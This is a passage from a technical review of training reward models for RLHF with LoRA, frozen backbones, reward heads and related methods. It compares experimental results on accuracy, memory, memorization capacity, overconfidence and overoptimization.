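| Head and whole backbone | 7.5 billion |

Training only the top layer updates ten times as many weights as LoRA but can take less computation, because the gradients don't have to pass back through the other 31 layers. With LoRA, gradients have to pass back through the whole model to reach the matrices in the lowest layer.

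Freezing the backbone completely saves even more computation, because the hidden state for each answer never changes. A developer can compute these vectors once, store them and train the head on them. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks with fewer than 600,000 weights on vectors from the language model Gemma 2B. Once the vectors were ready, training on 10,000 samples and testing on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. With LoRA on Gemma 2B, the same work took 79 minutes on a graphics card.

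Sun and colleagues compared small networks, which take less compute to train, with language models trained as reward models. Their labels came from larger reward models, not from people. On harmlessness, the small networks consistently matched the language models. On helpfulness, they did worse than Gemma 2B, which gained more from additional and more accurate labels. The small networks were competitive when labels were few or unreliable.

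Scoring can also take very little extra compute. A language model computes hidden states as it writes an answer, and a small network can use them to score the answer without another pass through a large model. This works only if the model that writes the answers is also the frozen backbone.

### One backbone for several models

Reinforcement learning often needs other large models in memory besides the reward model. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the original policy, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. PPO, a widely used algorithm, also has a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect.

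If the policy and the reward model are LoRA versions of the same backbone, the system can store the backbone once and switch adapters. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. With the policy's adapter on, the model writes answers.
2. With all adapters off, the original model computes the probabilities it would have given to the same tokens.
3. With the reward adapter and the reward head on, the model scores the answers.
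4. With the policy's adapter on again, training updates that adapter and leaves everything else unchanged.

For Llama 3 8B, three separate models would take 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A shared backbone takes 16 gigabytes, and each rank-8 adapter adds about 42 megabytes. The system must still run the backbone separately for each role, so switching adapters saves memory but not computation. It also can't merge the adapters into the backbone, because each role needs the original weights.

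Hugging Face's *Examples of using peft with trl to finetune 8-bit models* explains how to set this up with its reinforcement-learning library. The reward adapter and the policy adapter must start from exactly the same weights. Hugging Face describes the feature as experimental and notes that nobody has extensively tested whether training converges.

In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested a related design called Hydra. They first fine-tuned all the weights of a backbone with two heads, one for predicting text and one for scoring answers. During PPO they froze this model and added one set of LoRA matrices for the policy and another for the critic. With both sets turned off, a single pass gives the reference probabilities and the reward.

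With Llama 7B, this design used 15.9 gigabytes of memory for the models, compared with 53.2 for LoRA on separate copies. The freed memory allowed batches four times as large, and the time per sample fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. When the policy and the critic shared a single set of LoRA matrices, training became unstable and the answers got worse.

Training one model to both predict text and score answers didn't harm its performance as a reward model. With Llama 7B, Hydra scored 8.8 points higher than a separate reward model in validation accuracy on one dataset, 1.9 points higher on another, and almost the same on the other two. The text-prediction task may have helped preserve the backbone's features, but the joint models with clear gains were also trained at much lower learning rates, which may account for some of the difference.

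Sharing requires the reward model to be as large as the policy. A developer with separate models could choose a smaller reward model, but these comparisons leave out that option. Santacroce and colleagues acknowledge that Hydra saves less memory relative to such a setup.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on PaLM 2

Sidahmed and colleagues ran the main controlled comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning for text reward models, and also tested questions about images. They used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 (XXS, XS and S, from smallest to largest) and applied LoRA only to the attention matrices. In the headline results, LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on harmlessness (78.7% vs. 76.6%) and lower on helpfulness (82.2% vs. 83.2%).

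Those results come from the better-performing ranks. The next table shows accuracy at every rank for the S model, except on helpfulness, which uses XS. The last row covers a different kind of task, in which the reward model judges whether an action on a phone screen is correct.

| Accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.7 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
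| Harmlessness | 76.6 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| Helpfulness | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| Phone actions | 93.1 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.2 |

As LoRA's rank increases, accuracy rises steadily on phone actions, falls steadily on helpfulness, and peaks at an intermediate rank on harmlessness and summaries. Averaged over the four ranks, LoRA is 0.6 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on harmlessness, but 0.1 points less accurate on helpfulness, 0.9 on summaries and 1.4 on phone actions.

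Much of the variation between ranks may be chance. All the harmlessness accuracies are multiples of 1/512 after rounding, so the test probably used 512 pairs. The standard error would then be about 1.9 points, and rank 8's lead over full fine-tuning would be 13 pairs. The results show that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on these datasets, but not that any particular rank is best.

LoRA did worse on small backbones. With the XXS backbone, it trailed full fine-tuning by 2.2 points on summaries, 1.5 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, even though Sidahmed and colleagues used the best rank for each dataset. This may be because a larger model already represents more of what it needs to judge answers, so training has less to change.

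The savings in memory and time were more consistent than the differences in accuracy. LoRA used 43% to 56% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and trained 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. Removing a third of the arithmetic would make training 1.5 times as fast, and updating fewer weights at each step can save more time. LoRA saved less in the reinforcement learning that followed, where it used 27% less memory and ran 30% faster.

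Each method had its own learning rate, which makes this comparison fairer than many others. On harmlessness, the best rate was 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. On summaries, the best rates were 0.0001 and 0.00001. LoRA's best rate was thus 20 times higher on harmlessness and 10 times higher on summaries, in line with Thinking Machines Lab's advice to use a rate about ten times higher for LoRA. However, 0.00001 was the lowest rate that Sidahmed and colleagues tried on these two datasets, so full fine-tuning might have done better with a lower one. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* trained its LoRA reward model at a rate of 0.00001, which may have been too low.

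### Why these results don't settle the overfitting question

The preference datasets in the PaLM 2 experiments were large:

- **Summaries:** 92,000 comparisons.
- **Harmlessness:** 42,000 comparisons.
- **Helpfulness:** about 349,000 training pairs, built from votes on Reddit comments.

Even the smallest dataset has more preference pairs than InstructGPT's reward data had prompts, and a hundred times as many as a project with a few hundred labels would have. The comparison therefore doesn't test what happens when preference pairs are scarce.

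The training procedure would also have hidden some overfitting. On harmlessness, 5,000 steps of 128 comparisons each amount to about 15 passes over the data. Sidahmed and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy during training, so overfitting in later passes would not have affected the reported accuracy. This is good practice, but it means the results can't show which method overfits sooner.

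The tests used the same kinds of prompts and answers as the training data. Sidahmed and colleagues list overfitting as a risk of parameter-efficient methods, don't claim that LoRA reduces it, and call for tests of how well the reward models generalize.

### Tiny Reward Models

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) combined DoRA with frozen layers in much smaller backbones, two versions of ModernBERT with 150 million and 400 million weights. ModernBERT is a bidirectional model that learned to fill in hidden words. Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety.

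Unlike the usual reward model, this one picks the better of two answers by filling in a missing number. The prompt contains both answers, numbered 0 and 1, and ends with a sentence that leaves out the number of the better one. Pan also tried a classification head on a single token or on the average of all tokens, but the fill-in format worked much better. With this format, though, the model doesn't score each answer separately, so finding the best of 16 would take at least 15 comparisons.

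RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, gave these accuracies:

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million weights each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three specialists, 150 million weights each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One model for all three areas, 400 million weights | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion weights | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

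The large reasoning specialist slightly outperformed a reward model 175 times its size. Pan acknowledges that the two were not tested the same way, since a reward model receives only one answer at a time in official RewardBench tests. The chat specialist was much weaker, although first training it on ordinary conversations raised its accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%.

The results give little evidence of how much DoRA or freezing helped. Only the reasoning specialists used DoRA, and the others updated all the weights in their unfrozen layers. Pan reports that DoRA clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning, but gives no scores for that comparison and leaves separate tests of each technique to future work. DoRA's rank of 128 is also high for such a small model. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, the low-rank part has a quarter as many weights as the matrix.

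The best number of frozen layers followed no clear pattern. For chat, it was 26 in the large model and 2 in the small one. For safety, it was 7 in the large model and 12 in the small one. Among the large specialists, the chat model had the most frozen layers and about 183,000 training pairs, while the safety model had the fewest and about 42,000 pairs. If freezing mainly prevented overfitting, specialists with less data should have needed more frozen layers.

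### Soft prompts and prefixes

Few researchers have trained reward models with soft prompts or prefixes. The closest example is *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), which places trained vectors for each user before the input so that one reward model can score the same answer differently for different people. Without these vectors, the method becomes ordinary reward modelling. The soft prompt therefore adds information about the user, but the reward model still needs the rest of its training.

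*How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) trains prefixes for the policy instead, with the backbone frozen. A classification head on the same backbone supplies part of the reward by estimating which prefix produced an answer. This encourages different prefixes to produce different answers, but the head doesn't learn human preferences.

Limited software support may be one reason for the lack of examples. Hugging Face notes that its guide to LoRA and similar methods in reinforcement learning doesn't cover prompt tuning, which its library doesn't support. Another reason may be that both methods are sensitive to their training settings. Without a direct comparison on preference pairs, it is unclear whether a well-tuned soft prompt could match LoRA in a reward model.

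## Why training fewer weights might limit overfitting, and why it might not

Even the smallest LoRA adapter for a large backbone has room to memorize hundreds of times more labels than most projects collect. The usual argument for freezing most of a reward model, that fewer trained weights leave less room to memorize the training labels, therefore doesn't apply to LoRA. Training only the reward head does limit memorization, but the limit matters only when there are thousands of comparisons. If LoRA reduces overfitting, it must do so in some other way, for example by keeping the model close to the pretrained one.

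### How many labels a LoRA adapter can memorize

Each comparison has two possible labels, so the labels for 10,000 comparisons contain at most 10,000 bits. A model can memorize these labels without storing the prompts and answers, because it receives the texts again as input. Thinking Machines Lab cites a storage capacity of 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the 3 million weights of a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 6 million bits, 600 times as many as the labels contain. Full fine-tuning has far more capacity, but neither method is close to its limit with this many labels.

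Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this storage directly. They trained models to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only if it has memorized some of it. The table shows their results for a small language model with 2.2 million weights.

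| What they trained | Trained weights | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight. The soft prompt is the exception, because its capacity could be small enough to matter. At 0.19 bits per trained weight, a soft prompt of 20 vectors for an 8-billion-weight model would hold only about 16,000 bits, although this estimate extrapolates from a single run on a tiny model.

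The figure of 6 million bits could be too high for a reward model. It assumes very long training. The small model's results come from 256,000 steps, whereas a reward model may train for a few hundred. The figure also comes from storing text rather than labels. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per weight. Even at that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold 2.4 million bits. Very small additions to a model can also memorize data. *Memorization for Good* (2023) trained only 1,000 free parameters in GPT-2, and these were enough to memorize random orderings of bytes in under 1,000 passes.

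Ordinary training doesn't necessarily use an adapter's capacity to memorize. Tan and colleagues also trained a rank-4 adapter for three passes on 2,000 addition problems. The adapter had 2.2 million weights but stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems, presumably because learning to add was enough. They then planted arbitrary codes in another dataset, which the adapter could reproduce only from memory. It stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared four times, but only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once.

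A mistaken preference label is like one of these codes because the model can't infer it from the answers. How often training repeats an example may therefore matter more than how many weights it changes. The InstructGPT team's early trouble with repeated answers is consistent with this.

### How many labels a reward head can memorize

A linear head on a frozen backbone has a much lower limit. It ranks a pair correctly when w · (h_A − h_B) is positive, where A is the preferred answer. To memorize N labels, training must find one vector w that has a positive dot product with all N difference vectors. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2^N possible sets of labels allow this. If the vectors have d dimensions, the number is

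2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Dividing by 2^N gives the chance that a head can fit random labels. As *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains, this chance is 100% up to N = d, exactly one half at N = 2d, and close to zero for much larger N.

For a backbone with hidden states of width 2,048, the halfway point is 4,096 pairs. The head's chance of fitting random labels falls from 99.9% at 3,900 pairs to 0.1% at 4,300, and is practically zero at 10,000. Llama 3 8B's hidden states are twice as wide, so its halfway point is 8,192 pairs.

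Cover's theorem assumes that the difference vectors are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. Rankings violate this assumption. If a person ranks four answers, the six resulting pairs have only three independent differences, because (h_A − h_B) + (h_B − h_C) = h_A − h_C. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the limit is lower when the data lie in fewer dimensions than the vectors have. For example, if all the differences lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would be 1,000 pairs.

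The count also assumes random labels. Real labels follow patterns, so a head can fit many more of them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a head of 2,048 weights on a frozen vision-language model to prefer real captions to altered ones. All 540 combinations of learning rate, loss scale and weight decay they tried reached at least 99.5% accuracy on familiar pairs. Choosing among them by out-of-distribution accuracy changed the benchmark score by only 0.0003.

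The head's limited capacity does not prevent overfitting when comparisons are scarce. With 500 pairs in general position, a head of width 2,048 can fit any set of labels, including any mistaken ones. The limit starts to matter only at several thousand pairs, when overfitting is already a smaller problem.

### Inflated confidence under the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model can also overfit by becoming overconfident, even if it doesn't misrank any more pairs. Once it ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the training loss without changing any rankings.

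Suppose a model ranks all of its training pairs correctly but only 72% of new pairs, and gives every pair the same score gap.

| Score gap | Training loss | Loss on new pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 72% |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 2.24 | 72% |

A gap of 0.94 gives the lowest loss on new pairs, but training keeps widening the gap. At a gap of 2, the loss on new pairs is about the same as if all answers were scored equally, and at wider gaps it is higher. Accuracy doesn't change as the gap widens, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

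Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens for a linear model. If some weight vector w ranks every pair correctly, plain gradient descent makes w grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction settles on the one that separates the pairs by the widest margin. The smallest score gaps grow by about 1 each time the number of steps increases 2.7-fold, so stopping early can prevent much of this growth. Late in training, nearly all the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps, which in preference data probably include many of the mislabelled pairs.

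The theorem applies to a reward head trained without a penalty on a frozen backbone. It doesn't cover LoRA or the Adam optimizer, but the loss still falls as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, whichever weights developers train. LoRA's rank matters only if it is too low for the model to score the preferred response higher in every training pair, and by the capacity count even rank 1 is easily high enough. Training only the head has an advantage with 10,000 noisy comparisons, because the head usually can't fit them all, and the loss then reaches its minimum at finite weights.

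Inflated scores do no harm in best-of-n sampling if all the gaps between them grow in proportion, because the same answer still scores highest. In reinforcement learning, larger scores outweigh the penalty for drifting from the original model unless developers rescale them. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) also shows that when some predictions are near 0% or 100%, small changes in them can greatly change others. Suppose one model gives answer A a 99.99% chance of beating answer C, another gives it 98.01%, and both give C a 2% chance of beating answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B, and the second gives it 50.1%.

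Developers can limit the inflation by changing the labels or the loss. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that ordinary training treats every label as a probability of 1. With a target of 0.9, the score gap that minimizes the loss is 2.2 rather than infinite. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) updates the labels after each pass over the data, using the model's predicted probabilities. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the loss-minimizing gap finite. None of these remedies depends on how many weights training changes.

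### Staying close to the pretrained model

An adapter large enough to memorize its training data might still overfit less than full fine-tuning if it changes the model less. Biderman and colleagues found early evidence for this in 2024 by training Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science, with higher scores meaning less forgetting. After training on coding instructions, the average was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64.

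The rank-64 model also learned less. It solved 41.7% of coding problems after four passes, while full fine-tuning solved 49.7% at its best. At rank 256, LoRA solved 49.8% and still forgot less than full fine-tuning. In mathematics, this advantage mostly disappeared. After 16 passes, rank-256 LoRA scored 0.567 on the forgetting tests and full fine-tuning scored 0.559, and full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

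Biderman and colleagues also tried two standard ways of reducing overfitting in full fine-tuning. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and attention dropout randomly removes some of the attention between tokens during training. With either method, the model learned and forgot roughly as much as with ordinary full fine-tuning, and long runs with weight decay did worse overall. One likely reason is that weight decay normally pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values.

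Later work confirmed that LoRA often, but not always, forgets less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't fully explain LoRA's advantage. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial part of the model's earlier abilities. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for those abilities reduced this forgetting by about 4 percentage points.

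Even a rank-1 update can be arbitrarily large, because doubling B doubles the update BA without changing its rank. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studied a simplified model of attention in which the size of the update and the number of layers determined whether forgetting occurred. The effect of update size may be why the learning rate matters so much.

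Thinking Machines Lab gives a reason to expect LoRA and full fine-tuning to behave alike on small datasets. For small changes to a model, training on one example affects the prediction for another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. LoRA initially uses GAᵀ in place of the full gradient G, and multiplying by a random A roughly preserves these dot products, up to a constant factor. The argument holds only if LoRA is applied to the matrices that contain most of the weights. If it is, the two methods should produce reward models with similar mistakes after a short run. Many passes over a few hundred comparisons might change the model too much for the approximation to hold.

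### Feature distortion

A new reward head can damage the backbone's features even with plenty of training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-layer linear model to explain why.

Suppose a pretrained backbone computes the feature x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. In all the training examples, x₂ is 0. If a developer trains only the head, its weight v becomes 2, which gives the correct output even when x₂ isn't 0.

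Full fine-tuning changes both v and the backbone's weight on x₁. The weight on x₂ gets no gradient, because x₂ is always 0 in training. If v starts at 0 and training takes small steps, v ends at 1.25 and the weight on x₁ rises from 1 to 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model is right on every training example, but it multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping earlier would make this worse, because v would be further from 2.

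Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models with squared error. If the pretrained features are good and the new data vary in directions missing from the training data, full fine-tuning makes errors on the new data at every stage of training, whether the head starts at random values or at zero. As a remedy, they propose training the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then training everything. In the example, v reaches 2 in the first stage, which leaves no error for the second stage to correct.

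They tested this on ten image datasets that differ from the training images, such as photos after training on sketches.

| Method | Accuracy on familiar images (%) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The training sets ranged from 20,000 to over a million images, so scarce data don't explain the result. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution images to choose each method's learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning scored 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head. Full fine-tuning did better than training only the head on the two datasets most similar to the training images.

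The theorem doesn't cover LoRA. Because LoRA's matrix A starts with random values, training can change how the model responds even to directions missing from the training data. Training the head first should help with LoRA too, and it takes little extra compute.

With few comparisons, however, a reward head trained this way could fit every label by itself, including any wrong ones. As its predictions became more confident, the gradients would shrink and leave LoRA almost nothing to learn from. Kumar and colleagues penalized large weights in the head and chose the strength of the penalty using held-out data. A developer with a few hundred comparisons should do the same or stop the first stage early.

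### What generalization bounds prove

Several theorems relate LoRA's rank to the number of examples it needs. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) considers a rank-r update to a d × d matrix, trained on n examples. The expected loss on new data exceeds that of the best possible rank-r update by at most

C × r × d × log n / n

where C is an unspecified constant. In the worst case, no training method can do better than a constant times rd/n. The proof assumes that the loss can't change too abruptly, that A and B have limited size, and that the change the task requires has rank r or less. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) analyzes a version that keeps one of the two matrices at random values. There the gap between training and test performance grows with √(r/n).

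Both results suggest that a lower rank needs fewer examples, other things being equal, but they provide little information about an actual reward model. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 1 and 500 comparisons, rd/n is already about 8, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses a bound without unknown constants:

gap between training and test error ≤ √(2σ²I/n)

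Here σ is ½ for an error rate, and I is the information about the training data that the trained weights contain, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Training only the B matrices of a rank-1 adapter on all of Llama 3 8B means training 1.4 million weights, which at 16 bits each could contain 22 million bits. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound is then about 28, which is useless because error rates can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the weights would have to contain no more than about 290 bits of information about the data. Counting the weights can't show whether they meet this limit, because the amount of information they contain depends on the data and the training.

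The bounds also don't prove that LoRA overfits less than full fine-tuning, because a method with a smaller upper bound on its error can still have a larger actual error. The theorems usually assume independent examples, but preference pairs often share a prompt or an answer.

### Dropout and penalties on the LoRA matrices

*LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) proposes randomly disabling parts of A and B during training to stop the adapter from relying on particular combinations of dimensions. As *FedLoDrop* (2025) describes the procedure, each step sets random columns of A to zero, so some input dimensions don't affect the update, and random rows of B to zero, so the update leaves some output dimensions unchanged. With a dropout rate of 10% for each matrix, any one entry of BA stays active with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The original method also uses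 an ensemble at inference.

*ALLoRA* (2024) argues that dropout suits fine-tuning poorly. Over a long training run, dropout's random effects average out to something like a penalty on large weights, but over a short one they mostly add noise. This objection is especially relevant to small preference datasets, since three passes over 500 comparisons in batches of 32 take only about 47 steps.

A direct penalty on the squared size of the LoRA weights adds no such noise. It pulls the model towards its pretrained state, unlike ordinary weight decay in full fine-tuning, because the model is the same as the pretrained one when BA is zero. The penalty can also slow learning, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* found with its own penalty, so developers need held-out comparisons to choose its strength. It has to cover the reward head too if it is to limit inflated confidence, because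 otherwise the head can keep widening the score gaps by itself.

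## Experiments with small sets of text preferences

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much of a reward model to train when comparisons are few. They trained the same backbone on 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons. With 8,000, a LoRA reward model was more accurate than one with a frozen backbone on familiar kinds of prompts, but less accurate on one out-of-distribution test. With 40,000, the LoRA model was more accurate on every test. Adding a training loss that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text gave better results than either approach at all three sizes.

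### What a tenth of the data costs

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) trained two reward models on each of four preference datasets, one on all the training data and one on a 10% subset. The models trained on the subsets were 7 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.5% on UltraFeedback, for example, and from 70.2% to 62.4% on HH-RLHF.

Both models were trained for two passes over their data at the same batch size and learning rate, so the one with less data also received only a tenth as many updates. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from too little training. More passes or a higher learning rate would address undertraining, but either would make overfitting worse.

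### Frozen backbones and LoRA at three sizes

Yang and colleagues started from a version of Gemma 2B that already follows instructions. In some runs they froze the model and trained a nonlinear reward head, and in others they trained a linear head together with rank-32 LoRA. They tested the models on 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two out-of-distribution datasets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains people's choices between chatbot answers. The last column shows LoRA with the added text-generation loss.

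| Training comparisons | Test | Frozen backbone (%) | LoRA (%) | LoRA and text loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
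| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Fifty times as much data barely helped the frozen model, which gained 1.6 points on Unified-Feedback and lost 2.4 on HHH-Alignment. The LoRA model gained 6.0 and 8.3 points on the same benchmarks. Gemma's hidden states apparently don't contain everything the head needs to score answers well. The frozen model may also have learned too slowly, because all the models used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a head trained alone may need a higher one.

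After training on 8,000 comparisons, the frozen model scored 3.7 points higher on HHH-Alignment, its only clear lead. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the feature distortion that a new reward head can cause. The evidence is weak because HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The two models scored about the same on MT-Bench.

The LoRA model was 3.9 points more accurate on new pairs from Unified-Feedback, a difference far too large to be chance with 8,000 test pairs. Ordinary overfitting would have lowered accuracy on those pairs too, so the HHH-Alignment result doesn't show that either. If the HHH-Alignment result is real, LoRA learned something from the 8,000 training comparisons that was useful for similar prompts and harmful for different ones.

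Parameter-efficient training with LoRA didn't prevent the problem, since the model that fell behind used it. The 8,000-pair run almost certainly used LoRA, although one remark about it mentions "fine-tuning all parameters". The settings list LoRA as the fine-tuning method, and the only run described as full-parameter training used a different backbone and a much larger dataset.

The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference either. The frozen model's head had 2.1 million weights if it had the same shape as the nonlinear head in the last column's models, while LoRA at rank 32 on only the query and value matrices of Gemma 2B would have 3.7 million. It matters more that LoRA, unlike a head, can change the hidden states.

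Undertraining may have contributed to the frozen model's advantage. At 16 comparisons per update, two passes over 8,000 comparisons take only 1,000 updates. The learning rate was at most a tenth of the best rates Sidahmed and colleagues found for LoRA reward models, although they used other backbones. In Kumar and colleagues' theoretical example of feature distortion, stopping early increases the errors on unfamiliar data. A higher learning rate, or training the head first, might have removed that advantage.

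### Preserving text generation

Yang and colleagues kept the backbone's text output alongside the reward head, so that both use the same hidden states, and trained with two losses at once:

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

They call the result a generalizable reward model, or GRM. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability:

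text-generation loss = −log σ(β log π)

Here π is the probability of the whole preferred answer given the prompt, β is 0.1 and α is usually 0.01. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5 under the model. Then log π is about −139, and the text loss is about 13.9, almost exactly a tenth of the ordinary language-modelling loss. Multiplied by an α of 0.01, it adds about 0.14 to the total. The Bradley-Terry loss adds about 0.69 at the start of training, so the text loss is a small but noticeable part of the total.

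By the same arithmetic, the ordinary language-modelling loss with a weight of 0.001 should work about equally well. Yang and colleagues tried this with 40,000 comparisons and got 80.7% on HHH-Alignment, slightly better than the 78.7% in the table. Accuracy fell to 72.4% at a weight of 0.005, so it depends on the balance between the two losses.

Training with the text loss on 8,000 comparisons gave slightly better results on all three tests than training without it on 40,000. On Unified-Feedback, the model trained with the text loss on 40,000 comparisons was only 0.6 points behind the ordinary LoRA model trained on 400,000, and it was ahead on both of the other tests. The models with the text loss also had a nonlinear reward head, which could account for some of the gain. However, a version with a linear head also did well on RewardBench, averaging 78.3% with 40,000 comparisons and the larger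 backbone Mistral 7B, compared with 68.2% for ordinary LoRA.

The idea comes from a theoretical argument in which a reward model learns from comparisons while a hypothetical policy maximizes the reward model's score. The best such policy has an exact formula, and substituting it into the objective gives the Bradley-Terry loss plus two text-generation losses. Yang and colleagues then replace the hypothetical policy with an ordinary text output that shares the reward model's hidden states. This replacement is an approximation, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

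Two further experiments suggest that the benefit comes mainly from protecting the hidden states:

- **No text output:** A simpler penalty based on the same theory raises the scores of preferred answers directly. With 40,000 comparisons, it brought no consistent improvement.
- **Unrelated text:** Applying the text loss to general pretraining text raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 74.5% with 40,000 comparisons. Text from the preference data did better still, at 78.7%.

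Besides using the text loss with LoRA, Yang and colleagues used it to fully fine-tune Llama 3 8B on one of the largest open preference datasets. Their model averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, while another team's reward model with the same backbone and training data averaged 84.7%.

### Best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and wrong labels

To test for overoptimization, Yang and colleagues trained proxy models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 7 billion weights. They then sampled up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, chose the best with each proxy, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

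For some of the ordinary reward models, the gold score levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, which corresponds to about 150 answers per prompt. When Mistral 7B was the backbone, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and only 0.5 without it. The proxies' scores kept rising in both cases.

The weaknesses appeared sooner under reinforcement learning. Gold scores for the ordinary reward models began to fall early in training, while those for the models with the text loss rose along with the proxy scores. These runs had no penalty for drifting from the original policy, which makes them a harsher test than most real training. With Gemma 2B as the reward models' backbone, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the policy trained with the text-loss reward model on 68 of 100 prompts, and those of the policy trained with the ordinary one on 27.

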